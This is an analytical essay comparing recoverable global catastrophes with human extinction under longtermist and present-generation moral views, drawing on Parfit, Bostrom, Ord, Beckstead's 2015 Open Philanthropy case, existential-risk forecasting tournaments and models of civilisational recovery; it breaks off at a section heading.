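# Recoverable catastrophes and human extinction: which did AI safety organisations treat as urgent?

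## What a recoverable catastrophe is, and why two moral views rank it differently

Human extinction is the death of every human being, leaving no descendants. A recoverable catastrophe does vast harm, perhaps killing billions, but leaves survivors whose civilisation later regains its long-term prospects. Moral philosophers disagree about how much worse extinction is. Someone who cares mainly about the long future has reason to put extinction far ahead of any recoverable catastrophe, while someone who cares mainly about people alive today has reason to treat a pandemic that kills nearly everyone as nearly equal in urgency. This disagreement matters to AI safety organisations (the research groups, funders and companies that work, at least in part, on keeping advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm) because they have to choose which dangers to tackle first.

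### Parfit's three outcomes

Much of the discussion goes back to two pages of *Reasons and Persons*, by the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984). He compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%, each worse than the one before. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, and surveys of lay people broadly support his prediction. Parfit himself believed that the difference between the 99% war and the 100% war "is very much greater".

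Parfit's reason is that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so human history so far may be a tiny fraction of the whole. He expected two quite different groups to agree with him for this reason. Classical utilitarians would point to the lost happiness. People who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, and care instead about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, would argue that the highest achievements of these kinds lie in future centuries.

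Pettigrew (2022) quantified the comparison in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*. Suppose that 10 billion people could live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and that the 99% war cuts the population from 8 billion to 80 million but humanity recovers within a thousand years. The war then destroys a little under 8,000 billion years of human life. Killing the last 80 million as well destroys more than 9 billion billion years, over a million times as much.

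Parfit's argument depends on the survivors of the 99% war rebuilding, though he does not say explicitly that they do. If they gradually die out, or live at subsistence forever, the 99% war destroys about as much of the future as the 100% war does.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and the cases in between

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition of "existential risk", as given in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), covers any risk that could cause "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently destroy most of what such life might have achieved. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts such catastrophes into extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, and a permanent dystopia. An existential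 catastrophe therefore need not kill everyone, or even be bad for the people alive when it happens. In a podcast interview about the book, the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave the example of everyone painlessly disappearing at the end of a natural life.

A sub-extinction catastrophe is any event that does vast harm but leaves human survivors. Not all such catastrophes are recoverable, because the survivors may never recover. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a much smaller population at subsistence, with no advanced technological civilisation ever re-emerging. This is an existential catastrophe even though people survive. Bostrom classifies the same outcome as "permanent stagnation", along with a variant in which civilisation repeatedly rebuilds and collapses. A reference entry on the EA Forum,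 the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, classifies a global but reversible collapse as a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

"Global catastrophe" has no settled meaning. One definition Ord mentions requires a single disaster to kill at least 10% of everyone alive, or 800 million people today. He thinks the Black Death may have met this threshold, since it killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe and perhaps one in ten worldwide. The 1918 influenza spread almost everywhere but killed only a few percent of the world's population. European civilisation did not collapse after the Black Death, so the plague is the best candidate in recorded history for a recoverable catastrophe on that scale.

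The boundary between a recoverable catastrophe and extinction is less sharp than it looks, because the humanity people worry about losing may be more than a set of living human bodies. *‘Humanity’*, a philosophical paper on what the word refers to, describes a hypothetical catastrophe that leaves very few people alive. Many who object to extinction would find that outcome just as troubling. This is a reason to put little weight on whether the last few thousand people survive, except for the chance that they might start again.

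Nobody could tell, in the year after a disaster, whether it was recoverable. Greaves points out that even if a totalitarian takeover looked permanent, an observer at the time could not be certain that it was, because the regime might yet fall. The observer could only assign a probability to recovery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, separates a catastrophe's immediate severity from its recoverability. It defines recoverability as the probability, given that the catastrophe has happened, of avoiding three endpoints: biological extinction, permanent loss of sufficient civilisational capacity, and permanent loss of meaningful human agency. The non-recovery probability is one minus that figure, which is the chance that a catastrophe with survivors still ends humanity's long-term prospects.

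Bostrom's default is that recovery would come. Even after a global thermonuclear war and a complete collapse, he writes, one might expect people to rebuild eventually, and anyone who thinks otherwise owes an account of why they would not. He does not put a number on it. (Attempts to do so come up with the early funding policy of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker.)

### The ranking as arithmetic

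A simple formula captures most of the disagreement:

$$L = D + r \times F$$

Here *L* is the loss, *D* is the number of people the catastrophe kills, *r* is the probability of non-recovery and *F* is the number of future lives at stake. For extinction, *r* is 1. Longtermists give great weight to future generations, including whether they exist at all, so they count both terms. On a present-generation view, only or almost only harms and benefits to people alive now matter, so the second term drops out.

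Take 8 billion people alive now and, purely for illustration, 1,000 billion future lives. Extinction then costs 1,008 billion lives on the longtermist count. A catastrophe that kills 99% costs 7.92 billion plus whatever share of the future it puts at risk:

| Non-recovery probability after 99% die | Loss from the 99% catastrophe (billions of lives) | Loss from extinction (billions of lives) | Extinction is worse by a factor of |
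|---|---|---|---|
| Any (counting deaths now only) | 7.92 | 8 | 1.01 |
| 1% | 17.92 | 1,008 | 56 |
| 10% | 107.92 | 1,008 | 9 |
| 50% | 507.92 | 1,008 | 2 |

A longtermist who thinks recovery is nearly certain ranks extinction as dozens of times worse than a recoverable catastrophe. One who thinks recovery has a 50% chance ranks it as only twice as bad, which is not so far from the present-generation answer. Parfit's claim that the step from a 99% war to extinction is greater than the step from peace to a 99% war also depends on the probability of recovery. With these figures, his claim fails if the probability of non-recovery rises above roughly 50%.

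The figure of 1,000 billion is small by the standards of this literature. Bostrom's most cautious estimate is $10^{16}$ future lives, based on a billion people living on Earth at a time for a billion years. Using his number instead raises the factor at a 1% non-recovery probability only from 56 to about 100, and the factor at 50% stays at 2. Once future lives far outnumber the deaths, the factor is close to one divided by the non-recovery probability, whatever the exact size of the future. The size of the future matters enormously only if recovery is practically certain, in which case the factor is again Pettigrew's million or so.

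For someone who counts only people alive now, extinction and a recoverable catastrophe rank close together only if the catastrophe kills nearly everyone. Extinction kills four times as many people as a catastrophe that kills 2 billion, and ten times as many as one that kills 800 million. Such a person would still have reason to rank extinction well ahead of either catastrophe, other things being equal, but by a factor of 4 or 10 rather than 100 or a million.

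The formula leaves things out. It treats a life that never begins as a loss equal to a death. It ignores the people who would have lived during the centuries of rebuilding. And it assumes that the future is worth having, which Pettigrew does not take for granted: a long future might contain vast misery, and he argues that someone sufficiently averse to risk would then do better to hasten extinction than to prevent it. (He presents this as a conclusion that will trouble many people, and goes on to look for ways to resist it.)

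Some writers prefer not to use finite numbers. *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), a paper on when to forbid risky technologies outright, holds that complete destruction is more than ten times as bad as the destruction of a tenth, and that the harm "diverges to infinity" as destruction approaches 100%. This is broadly in line with Parfit's view, but it works poorly for ranking catastrophes because the paper also holds that any non-zero probability of infinite harm is infinitely bad. If so, a 99% catastrophe with a tiny chance of permanent collapse is exactly as bad as extinction.

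Bostrom's working rule, which he calls "maxipok", is easier to apply. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Read literally, it counts both peace and a war that kills 99% of people as OK outcomes, provided humanity fully recovers from the war. Bostrom presents maxipok as a rule of thumb, not an absolute principle, so it doesn't imply that he is indifferent to billions of deaths. Even so, the longtermist ranking can heavily favour reducing existential risk. On Bostrom's cautious estimate of the number of future lives, cutting that risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million people.

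The same choice can change policy on physical risks just as much. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* first calculates the expected loss of life from a catastrophe by counting only immediate deaths. It then adds future lives, which lowers the tolerable chance of catastrophe to far below $10^{-22}$ per year. The paper favours counting future lives, but holds that policy should follow the majority view, which may differ.

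### Should the second term count?

The case against counting it starts from the thought that someone who never exists loses nothing. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, lays out the structure with two groups: people who do or will exist whether or not humanity survives, and people who will exist only if it does. Extinction takes nothing from anyone in the second group, because there is then no one in it. Roberts is replying to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who has the intuition that extinction is the worst of all practically possible outcomes. Ord himself once felt the pull of the opposite thought. A review of his book in The New York Review of Books quotes his admission that as a younger man he sometimes took comfort in the idea that the destruction of humanity might not be bad at all. (The reviewer found his later case for the opposite conclusion incomplete.)

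Parfit argued against this view with an example from ordinary policy. Large decisions change who meets whom, and so who is born. A reckless energy policy might cause a catastrophe centuries from now, but the victims would not have existed under a more careful policy, so the reckless choice is worse for none of them. If only effects on particular people count, it is hard to say what is wrong with the reckless choice. Parfit thought something was plainly wrong with it and concluded that morality needs a principle that does not depend on who is affected, though he conceded that he had not found one. McMahan (1986) applied the broader view to nuclear deterrence, arguing that it is too narrow to ask only whether people today would be better off "red or dead", since existing generations are not the only ones that count.

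Greaves is careful here, and I think rightly treated the matter as open.

If the goodness of the world is the sum of everyone's welfare, it follows naturally that premature extinction is enormously bad. She finds it much less clear what follows from "person-affecting" views, which tie good and bad to effects on particular people.

### Views in between

Many people hold neither view in its pure form. Someone might, for example, give future generations some weight, but less with each passing year. If there are 100 million births a year for ever, and their weight is discounted at 1% a year, the whole future counts for as much as 10 billion lives today. Extinction is then a little over twice as bad as a catastrophe that kills 99% of people and carries a 1% chance of non-recovery. The gap shrinks further if rebuilding takes centuries, because the nearest generations carry most of the weight. Ord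 thinks this kind of discounting is indefensible. A 1% rate implies that an event 10,000 years away matters about 20,000 times as much as the same event 11,000 years away, which hardly anyone believes.

Other views treat extinction as especially bad without adding up future lives. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that billions of people will die even if humanity does not go extinct, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference is that others will survive them. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper on extinction risk and impatience, mentions the loss of human history and heritage as part of what makes extinction worse than all the individual deaths combined. Bostrom adds that an existential catastrophe would frustrate many strong preferences. Those preferences belong to people alive now, which complicates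 the present-generation view. If these people care a great deal about humanity continuing, extinction harms them beyond killing them, and the factor of 1.01 is too low.

Ord also gives reasons from the past and from humanity's character. Following Edmund Burke, he describes civilisation as a partnership of generations. People alive now inherited it from some 10,000 earlier generations, and they would fail in a duty if they were the first not to pass it on. If humanity recovers from a catastrophe, civilisation is still passed on, so this reason supports the longtermist ranking. The reason from character treats humanity as a single agent with virtues and vices of its own, an idea that Sandberg (2025) quotes in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*. This reason separates recoverable catastrophe from extinction much less well, because an agent that blunders into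 killing billions of its members has shown imprudence whether or not it later recovers.

### What a change of view would look like

If AI safety organisations had moved from longtermist to present-generation reasons, their choices should have changed in ways an outsider could look for.

The first place to look is an organisation's threat model, its account of which harms it guards against and how they would come about. If the organisation acts on present-generation reasons, its threat model should rank dangers by expected deaths. It should treat AI or biological catastrophes that stop short of extinction as about as urgent as extinction, at least when they kill nearly everyone. Its harm threshold, the number of deaths or amount of damage at which an outcome counts as catastrophic under a policy or law, could be well below extinction. For a longtermist, an attack that kills 2 billion people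 matters mostly because it might lead to permanent collapse. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, can destroy humanity's long-term potential without killing anyone. A longtermist would rank such a takeover close to extinction, but for someone who counts only people alive now, it could be much less bad than a pandemic, depending on how people live afterwards.

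A longtermist grantmaker should pay more for work on the few pathogens or AI failures that could kill everyone, and for whatever would help a small group of survivors rebuild. A grantmaker concerned with the present generation should fund whatever saves the most lives per dollar, including in disasters from which recovery is nearly certain. It might also leave the field. The EA Forum's entry on the ethics of existential risk notes that a moral view can count reducing existential risk as good without making it a priority. If the work is hard and no longer far more important than everything else, other causes may do more good.

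Public statements are the easiest evidence to find, but also the weakest. We would expect a present-generation advocate to talk about mass death and the audience's own lives and children, with no special emphasis on the last 1%, but a longtermist trying to persuade people might do the same. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that the most obvious reasons to care are rooted in the present, but that the long-term future is the reason that moves him most. He said that arguments from enormous numbers of future people convince "not very many", and that he had always found them a bit like a trick. His book offers several justifications so that a reader who accepts any one of them has a reason to act.

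Smaller catastrophes may get attention because work on them wins wider support, but there are three rival explanations. Smaller catastrophes are more likely, which can outweigh their smaller size on any moral view. They may also not be recoverable, in which case a longtermist has reason to worry about them for the sake of the future. And they may lead to larger ones, as when a pandemic or a limited war leaves governments less able to handle whatever comes next. Bostrom thinks the indirect effect of saving a billion lives on total existential risk, whether good or bad, almost certainly matters more than the direct benefit.

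All four are available to a committed longtermist, so an organisation's work on pandemics or cyberattacks is only weak evidence of its moral view. How informative its priorities are depends on how likely the catastrophe is relative to extinction. Take a catastrophe that kills 2 billion people and has a 1% non-recovery probability. Its loss is 2 billion lives on the present-generation count and 12 billion on the longtermist count, against 8 billion and 1,008 billion for extinction. If it is twice as likely as extinction, extinction has the larger expected loss on both counts. If it is a hundred times as likely, the smaller catastrophe has the larger expected loss on both. The counts disagree only when it is between 4 and 84 times as likely, so only in that range can an observer infer which count an organisation is using from whether it puts the smaller catastrophe first.

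Real decisions are more complicated, because cost, expertise and the chance of success differ between projects, and few organisations publish the probabilities they use. It also matters when an organisation started working on each kind of catastrophe. If it worked on both from the beginning, the fact that it works on both now is not evidence that its view has changed.

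## Open Philanthropy's 2015 case for working on both kinds of catastrophe

By 2015 Open Philanthropy, then a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and now called Coefficient Giving, was planning work on both recoverable catastrophes and human extinction. In August of that year, one of its staff defended doing so in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Beckstead 2015). Beckstead assumes the longtermist view, which he had defended in his dissertation, that what matters overwhelmingly is whether civilisation eventually realises a large part of its potential. He argues that someone who believes this should still work on catastrophes that leave survivors.

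Open Philanthropy's published reasoning in 2015 was longtermist, although its list of causes that year (pandemics, AI, geoengineering and geomagnetic storms) could also have come from a funder that counted only people alive at the time. A similar list from a later year is therefore not evidence that its view had changed.

### Level 1 and Level 2

Beckstead sorts catastrophes by what they do directly. A Level 1 event kills hundreds of millions of people, as an extreme pandemic might. A Level 2 event kills everyone, as a pandemic engineered for that purpose might. He avoids the term "existential risk" on purpose, because whether a Level 1 event is an existential catastrophe depends on what happens over the following centuries, and that is what he wants to find out. (Open Philanthropy's own definition of a global catastrophic risk also turned on the long run. It covered anything bad enough to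 worsen humanity's very long-term trajectory, from a dramatic slowdown in living standards to extinction.)

Beckstead then contrasts two strategies for protecting humanity's long-term potential: a "Level 2 focus", which puts almost all the effort into preventing extinction, and a "dual focus", which covers both levels on the grounds that Level 1 events threaten the future about as much. He associates the Level 2 focus with the Future of Humanity Institute (Bostrom's research centre at Oxford), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, an AI safety group) and many effective altruists. His example is Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former executive director, who had argued that bunkers and stockpiles would bring enough people through a nuclear war or a supervirus to preserve the species, whereas a superintelligent machine could seek out the survivors. By 2015 Muehlhauser worked at GiveWell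 and commented on Beckstead's draft, so this was partly an argument among colleagues.

Beckstead's own case starts from his belief that, for almost every risk he knows of, Level 1 events are much more likely than Level 2 events. He expects most advocates of the Level 2 focus to agree. He also believes that civilisation might never fully recover from a Level 1 event, though he calls the probability highly uncertain and guesses that recovery is "significantly more likely than not". Multiplying the two likelihoods, without putting a number on either, he concludes that Level 1 events pose a total risk to the future "in the same rough ballpark" as Level 2 events. He says that if he and his colleagues changed their minds about this conclusion, they might substantially change their approach.

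AI is the one exception he allows. He thinks deliberate misuse of advanced AI is arguably more likely than extinction caused by a powerful AI with the wrong values, but calls this the most debatable of his examples. He concludes that the two may be comparably likely for AI.

Beckstead also mentions three reasons for a dual focus that he does not use in his argument: Level 1 events may attract broader support, they may be easier to plan for, and the longtermist premise may be mistaken. The third reason would allow a case based on the interests of people alive today. He doesn't develop it, so we can't tell from his post how much it influenced the people around him.

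### How survivors might fail to recover

Beckstead's general reason for doubting recovery is that nobody really understands why the progress of the last few centuries happened. When he asked some historians about this, David Christian told him that something like industrialisation was more or less inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge from one generation to the next, but warned that many historians distrust such claims. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thought the progress depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe, without which nobody would have developed antibiotics or computers.

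Past disasters don't help much in judging whether civilisation would recover from a global catastrophe. On the estimates Beckstead uses, the Black Death killed 17–45% of the world's population, well above Ord's figure of perhaps one in ten. But it came before the rapid progress began, so there was less progress to disrupt. The 1918 influenza and the two world wars each killed about 5% or less. Beckstead compares our position to that of someone looking after a sapling with very little experience of saplings, who could hardly be confident that it would still grow into a great redwood after losing 40% of its branches.

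He also describes specific ways things could go wrong. The catastrophe might fall hardest on the fairly small number of places that produce most innovative science. Scientists pass on much of their craft in person, so it could be lost with them, and progress might stall for decades or revert to a pre-industrial pace. During a long stall, a second disaster could drive humanity extinct, perhaps through technology left over from before the first. Survivors might also use up the accessible fossil fuels before finding a replacement, or scientific culture might never return.

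Other mechanisms are political and don't require civilisation to collapse. A catastrophe could shift power from open societies to authoritarian ones, and advanced technology might then make an authoritarian regime permanent. A catastrophe could also end the long decline in war between states. (Beckstead recalls that the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme.) Institutions weakened by the catastrophe might make an irreversible mistake with some later technology. Beckstead thinks the risk of a superintelligent AI with the wrong values would be much higher if an authoritarian regime in a violent world oversaw its development.

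Beckstead considers whether a catastrophe could improve the long-term outlook, either by serving as a warning or by setting back industry more than wisdom, so that civilisation is more mature when it reaches the most dangerous technologies. He replies that warnings tend to be specific; the 1918 influenza, for example, did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. He also thinks that good people and institutions matter more than a few extra decades, because it is hard to prepare for a technology that far in advance. He concedes that his overall judgement on this question would be hard to justify formally.

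These considerations give good reason to think the probability of non-recovery is above zero. But we can't use them to determine whether it is 10% or 0.1%, and Beckstead's conclusion depends on how high it is.

### The break-even

The loss formula, with its illustrative 1,000 billion future lives, shows how high the probability has to be. Suppose that a catastrophe which kills 2 billion people is *k* times as likely as extinction, and that its non-recovery probability is *r*. The expected losses, in billions of lives, are equal when

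$$k \times (2 + 1{,}000\,r) = 1{,}008$$

If the catastrophe is ten times as likely as extinction, *r* has to be about 10%; if it is a hundred times as likely, *r* only has to be 0.8%. With Bostrom's much larger future, the break-even value of *r* is 1/*k*, which gives 10% and 1%.

Beckstead claimed only that the two kinds of catastrophe were in "the same rough ballpark", not that they were equal. If that means within a factor of ten, a catastrophe ten times as likely as extinction qualifies with a non-recovery probability of only 0.8%. That is much easier to believe than the 10% needed for equality, but rough similarity is a weaker reason to divide a budget evenly.

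Both numbers in this calculation depend on how severe the catastrophe is. A disaster that kills 10% of people is presumably much likelier than one that kills 90%, but much less likely to end civilisation for good. We therefore can't multiply the likelihood of the first by the non-recovery probability of the second. This is an easy mistake to make because "hundreds of millions dead" covers a wide range of severity.

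### How much likelier are the smaller catastrophes?

The best evidence on Beckstead's first premise comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They forecast the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of at least 10% of all people within five years, and the chance of extinction, defined to include any fall in the population to below 5,000.

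The all-cause medians in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the nuclear ones from its *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. Under the tournament's wording, an extinction event also counts as a catastrophe, so the fourth column subtracts the extinction median from the catastrophe median before taking the ratio. This subtraction is only a rough guide. The last column applies the formula above.

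| Forecasters and cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Catastrophe with survivors is likelier by a factor of | Break-even non-recovery probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 53 | 1.7% |
| Nuclear experts, nuclear weapons | 8% | 0.55% | 14 | 7% |
| Superforecasters, all causes | 9% | 1% | 8 | 12% |
| Experts, all causes | 20% | 6% | 2.3 | 43% |

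Both groups' forecasts support Beckstead's premise for nuclear weapons, but the experts' forecasts for all causes together don't. The experts thought a catastrophe with survivors was only a little over twice as likely as extinction, so the probability of not recovering would have to be 43% for the two to deserve equal weight. AI probably explains much of the difference. The superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%, five times their figure for nuclear weapons, and AI was also the risk on which the experts and superforecasters were furthest apart. Beckstead treated AI as a possible exception to his argument, and for people who think AI is the largest risk, that exception covers most of what worries them.

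Forecasts for pathogens are harder to use. Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the Institute, reports a median extinction risk of 1.01% among biorisk experts, more than eighty times the superforecasters' 0.012%. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey. For smaller outbreaks, several teams of forecasters started from how often pathogens have killed more than 1% of the world's population within five years, which implies a 20–24% chance of it happening again by 2100. Most forecasters went lower, citing vaccines, antibiotics and better public health. Even without that adjustment, such a pandemic is only about 20 times as likely as extinction on the biorisk experts' figure, though more than 1,500 times as likely on the superforecasters'. The 1% threshold is also 80 million people, well short of a Level 1 event.

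All these ratios divide by a very small probability, and people are bad at estimating very small probabilities. In a parallel survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. A member of the Institute's staff thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the topic. But even a small effect could turn a factor of 53 into several hundred. The sample of experts may also lean towards people who already worried about extinction, since about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

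Later work has not settled which group to believe. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. These were short-range questions on topics such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy, so they are weak evidence about extinction by 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion and incentives to persuade left both sides' views roughly unchanged. In a larger 2024 survey by the Institute and Open Nuclear Network, nuclear policy experts estimated a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, but that figure alone doesn't show how likely catastrophe is relative to extinction.

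So the first premise holds for nuclear war, by a factor of between 14 and 53. It probably holds for pandemics, though nobody can confidently say by what factor, and it may well fail for AI.

### Would people survive, and would they rebuild?

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez considers how likely the survivors of three hypothetical catastrophes would be to die out within about a generation. In the mildest, half the population dies but infrastructure and climate are unaffected, and she considers extinction "exceedingly unlikely". In the next, 90% die and the survivors face a nuclear winter and widespread destruction, and she considers it "very unlikely". In the worst, something like a severe nuclear winter combined with biological weapons kills 99.99% of people and leaves 800,000 alive, and she considers it "fairly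 unlikely".

Part of Rodriguez's reasoning is that survivors would have time to learn. They could use the food, tools and fuel left by the dead, which would last longer the more people had died. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she estimated that food and grain stocks would last days or perhaps a couple of weeks if half of humanity survived, but years if only 1% did. Between one and two billion people already practise subsistence farming and would have less to learn than everyone else.

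Survivors would also live in many separate places. Suppose that 8 million people are left, in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is $0.99^{800}$, or about 1 in 3,000. But a long global winter would hit all the groups at once, which would make extinction more likely than that. If the same 8 million people live in 80 groups of 100,000, and each group still has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction rises to 45%. Rodriguez finds it hard to believe, though, that groups of that size would fail so often. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not only when between 8,000 and 80,000 people remain.

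This supports Muehlhauser's side of the argument. If a catastrophe kills 2 billion people, the chance that the remaining 6 billion all die in the aftermath adds almost nothing to the probability of non-recovery. But Rodriguez deliberately considered only fairly direct paths to extinction. She left out the possibility of a second catastrophe, centuries of stagnation or permanent dystopia, which were most of Beckstead's concern.

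She considered stagnation in a separate draft on the EA Forum. She assumed that the survivors' descendants lose both farming and industry and have to start again as hunter-gatherers. Her best guess was that they would regain modern technology in 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions. She then estimated how likely a natural disaster was to wipe them out before then, using an annual extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted. This gave a probability of recovery between 97% and 99.99%.

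In the terms used above, that is a 0.01% to 3% probability of non-recovery. The top of the range is above the superforecasters' break-even for nuclear weapons (1.7%) but below the experts' (7%). The estimate covers only natural dangers, not any weapons that the survivors keep or rebuild. Rodriguez has also marked the draft as outdated. She now thinks stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

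On the other hand, the range applies to a world that has fallen back to hunting and gathering, which killing 2 billion people might not bring about. Most of the experts Rodriguez spoke to thought it exceedingly unlikely that food, water and power systems would fail everywhere, even if half the population died. Some disagreed, including Lewis Dartnell, who supervised her research and wrote a book on how to rebuild civilisation. They tend to point to how much modern economies depend on one another. Rodriguez also noted in the interview that, at the growth rate of the 1960s, humanity could make up a 90% loss in about a century.

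### What if the second attempt is harder?

Regaining modern technology may not be enough for a rebuilt civilisation to survive, because it would again have nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens and would have to live with them until it was secure. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (Arepo, 2025) proposes a model of this dangerous period, in which "success" means that humanity spreads stably to other stars. If the annual risk of a civilisation-ending disaster is *p* and the period lasts *N* years, the chance of getting through it is $(1-p)^N$.

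On Arepo's most favourable figures, *p* is 0.1% and *N* is 120. Humanity entered its dangerous period in 1945 and has survived 80 years of it. That leaves 40 years, so the chance of success is $0.999^{40}$, or 96%.

A collapse lowers this chance in two ways. The next civilisation has to survive the whole period, not just the last third of it. The period is also longer, because the present civilisation has burned much of the accessible coal and oil, mined the richest ores, and left refined metal to corrode. Arepo represents the longer period by multiplying *N* by a "friction" factor. The table gives the results for a single collapse. Its first row applies the same formula but assumes no depletion.

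| Friction | Length of the second dangerous period (years) | Chance of success | Share of the original chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 89% | 8% |
| 1.4 times | 170 | 84% | 12% |
| 4 times | 480 | 62% | 36% |
| 16 times | 1,920 | 15% | 85% |

The last column can be compared with the non-recovery probability, because losing 36% of the chance of a good future is, in expectation, as bad as a 36% risk of losing that future entirely. All four figures, including the one that ignores depletion, are above the break-evens for nuclear weapons. The drop is steeper with less favourable inputs. If the annual risk is 0.3% and the period lasts 155 years, a friction of 4 lowers the chance of success from 80% to 16%. Arepo concludes that longtermists should work on non-extinction catastrophes almost as urgently as on extinction, and arguably more urgently if such catastrophes are more likely.

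Michael Dickens, commenting on the post, objected that this "depends on the numbers". The model expresses a catastrophe as a fraction of an extinction, but it doesn't establish that the fraction is large, and he didn't think it was. He also pointed out that Arepo's parable of a civilisation picking apples from ever higher branches is about the difficulty of rebuilding, not about what happens afterwards. Arepo accepted the second point.

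Dickens is right about the numbers. The 40 years still to run in the favourable case are double Elon Musk's estimate of the time needed to develop a Mars colony, and the longest period in the essay, 360 years, comes from the two most conservative answers in an informal poll of five effective altruists. Arepo is quite open about this and says that friction is extremely hard to estimate even to within orders of magnitude. Dickens also wanted to see a model that compared these catastrophes with AI. Arepo agreed that one would be useful and offered a quick sum in the meantime: an annual catastrophe risk of 1–2% gives 20–35% over 10 to 20 years, and if each collapse then costs at least 10% of humanity's prospects, the total falls between the more cautious and the most pessimistic estimates of AI risk. (The bottom of that range should be nearer 10%, since that is what 1% a year comes to over ten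 years. The sum also uses an annual risk at least ten times as high as the essay's favourable case.)

Other longtermists give lower figures for the chance of non-recovery. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom Arepo quotes, puts the chance of recovering from a collapse at 95% or more with today's natural resources, and at less than 90% once the easily accessible fossil fuels are gone. Ord estimates the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at about 1 in 1,000. Dividing that by the tournament's 4% or 8% for a nuclear catastrophe gives a non-recovery probability of at most 2.5% or 1.3%. This is only a rough check, because the estimates come from different people and cover slightly different periods.

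Arepo's percentages also apply only once civilisation has collapsed, whereas the tournament asked about any disaster that kills 10% of people. If, for illustration, one in ten such disasters causes a global collapse, the figures in the table fall to 0.8%, 1.2%, 3.6% and 8.5%. The last two exceed the superforecasters' break-even for nuclear weapons, but only the last exceeds the experts'. All four figures still support Beckstead's weaker claim, because they put nuclear catastrophes within a factor of ten of nuclear extinction, whichever group's forecasts we use.

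For nuclear war, Beckstead's "rough ballpark" looks about right, and full equality is possible but unproven. His political mechanisms would raise the figure, since they can operate without a collapse, but nobody has quantified their effect. None of this helps much with AI. Arepo says the argument about depletion is irrelevant if human-level AI arrives within a decade or so and either kills everyone or solves all our other problems.

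### From a longer list to two causes

Open Philanthropy was concerned about disasters short of extinction before Beckstead's post. In an earlier post, written when it was part of GiveWell, it listed dangers that could halt or reverse the rise in living standards, including pandemics, climate change, resource scarcity and an oppressive government. It described the odds of complete extinction over the next hundred years or so as "quite low".

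In its 2015 update on priorities, Open Philanthropy put biosecurity first and made hiring someone to lead that work its top goal. Its second tier was AI, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), geomagnetic storms (disturbances from the Sun that can damage power grids), and work that cuts across several risks, such as food security. It considered biosecurity the most threatening risk on the list, except possibly AI. It judged threats by the probability of "a massive global disruption to civilization", which is closer to Beckstead's Level 1 than to his Level 2.

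Open Philanthropy still had questions about its second-tier causes. It would consider funding research on more robust power grids only after the consultant David Roodman had finished investigating conflicting claims about how much damage a geomagnetic storm could do. Few people worked on geoengineering research, so a new specialist might have had to build the field before finding anyone to fund. Open Philanthropy was unsure whether that would be wise, though it was strongly considering one grant. In AI, Musk had just committed $10 million to research, and it wasn't clear what gaps remained.

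By May 2026 the list of risks was shorter. The introduction to *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (Rosenfeld 2026) describes Coefficient Giving's Global Catastrophic Risks division as covering two funds, Navigating Transformative AI and Biosecurity. It is unclear when or why geomagnetic storms and geoengineering came off the list.

The conditions from 2015 suggest that the funder may have dropped the two causes for practical reasons, either because of Roodman's findings or because there were too few people to fund. Or it may have moved towards a Level 2 focus. Ord considers the two remaining causes the most likely to destroy humanity's long-term potential, at 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics over the next century. But the funder already thought in 2015 that these two were the most likely to cause massive disruption, so it might just have concentrated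 on the top of its old list. A funder that cared only about people alive today could have made the same choice if it thought AI and pandemics were the most likely to kill them.

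## Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case for people alive today

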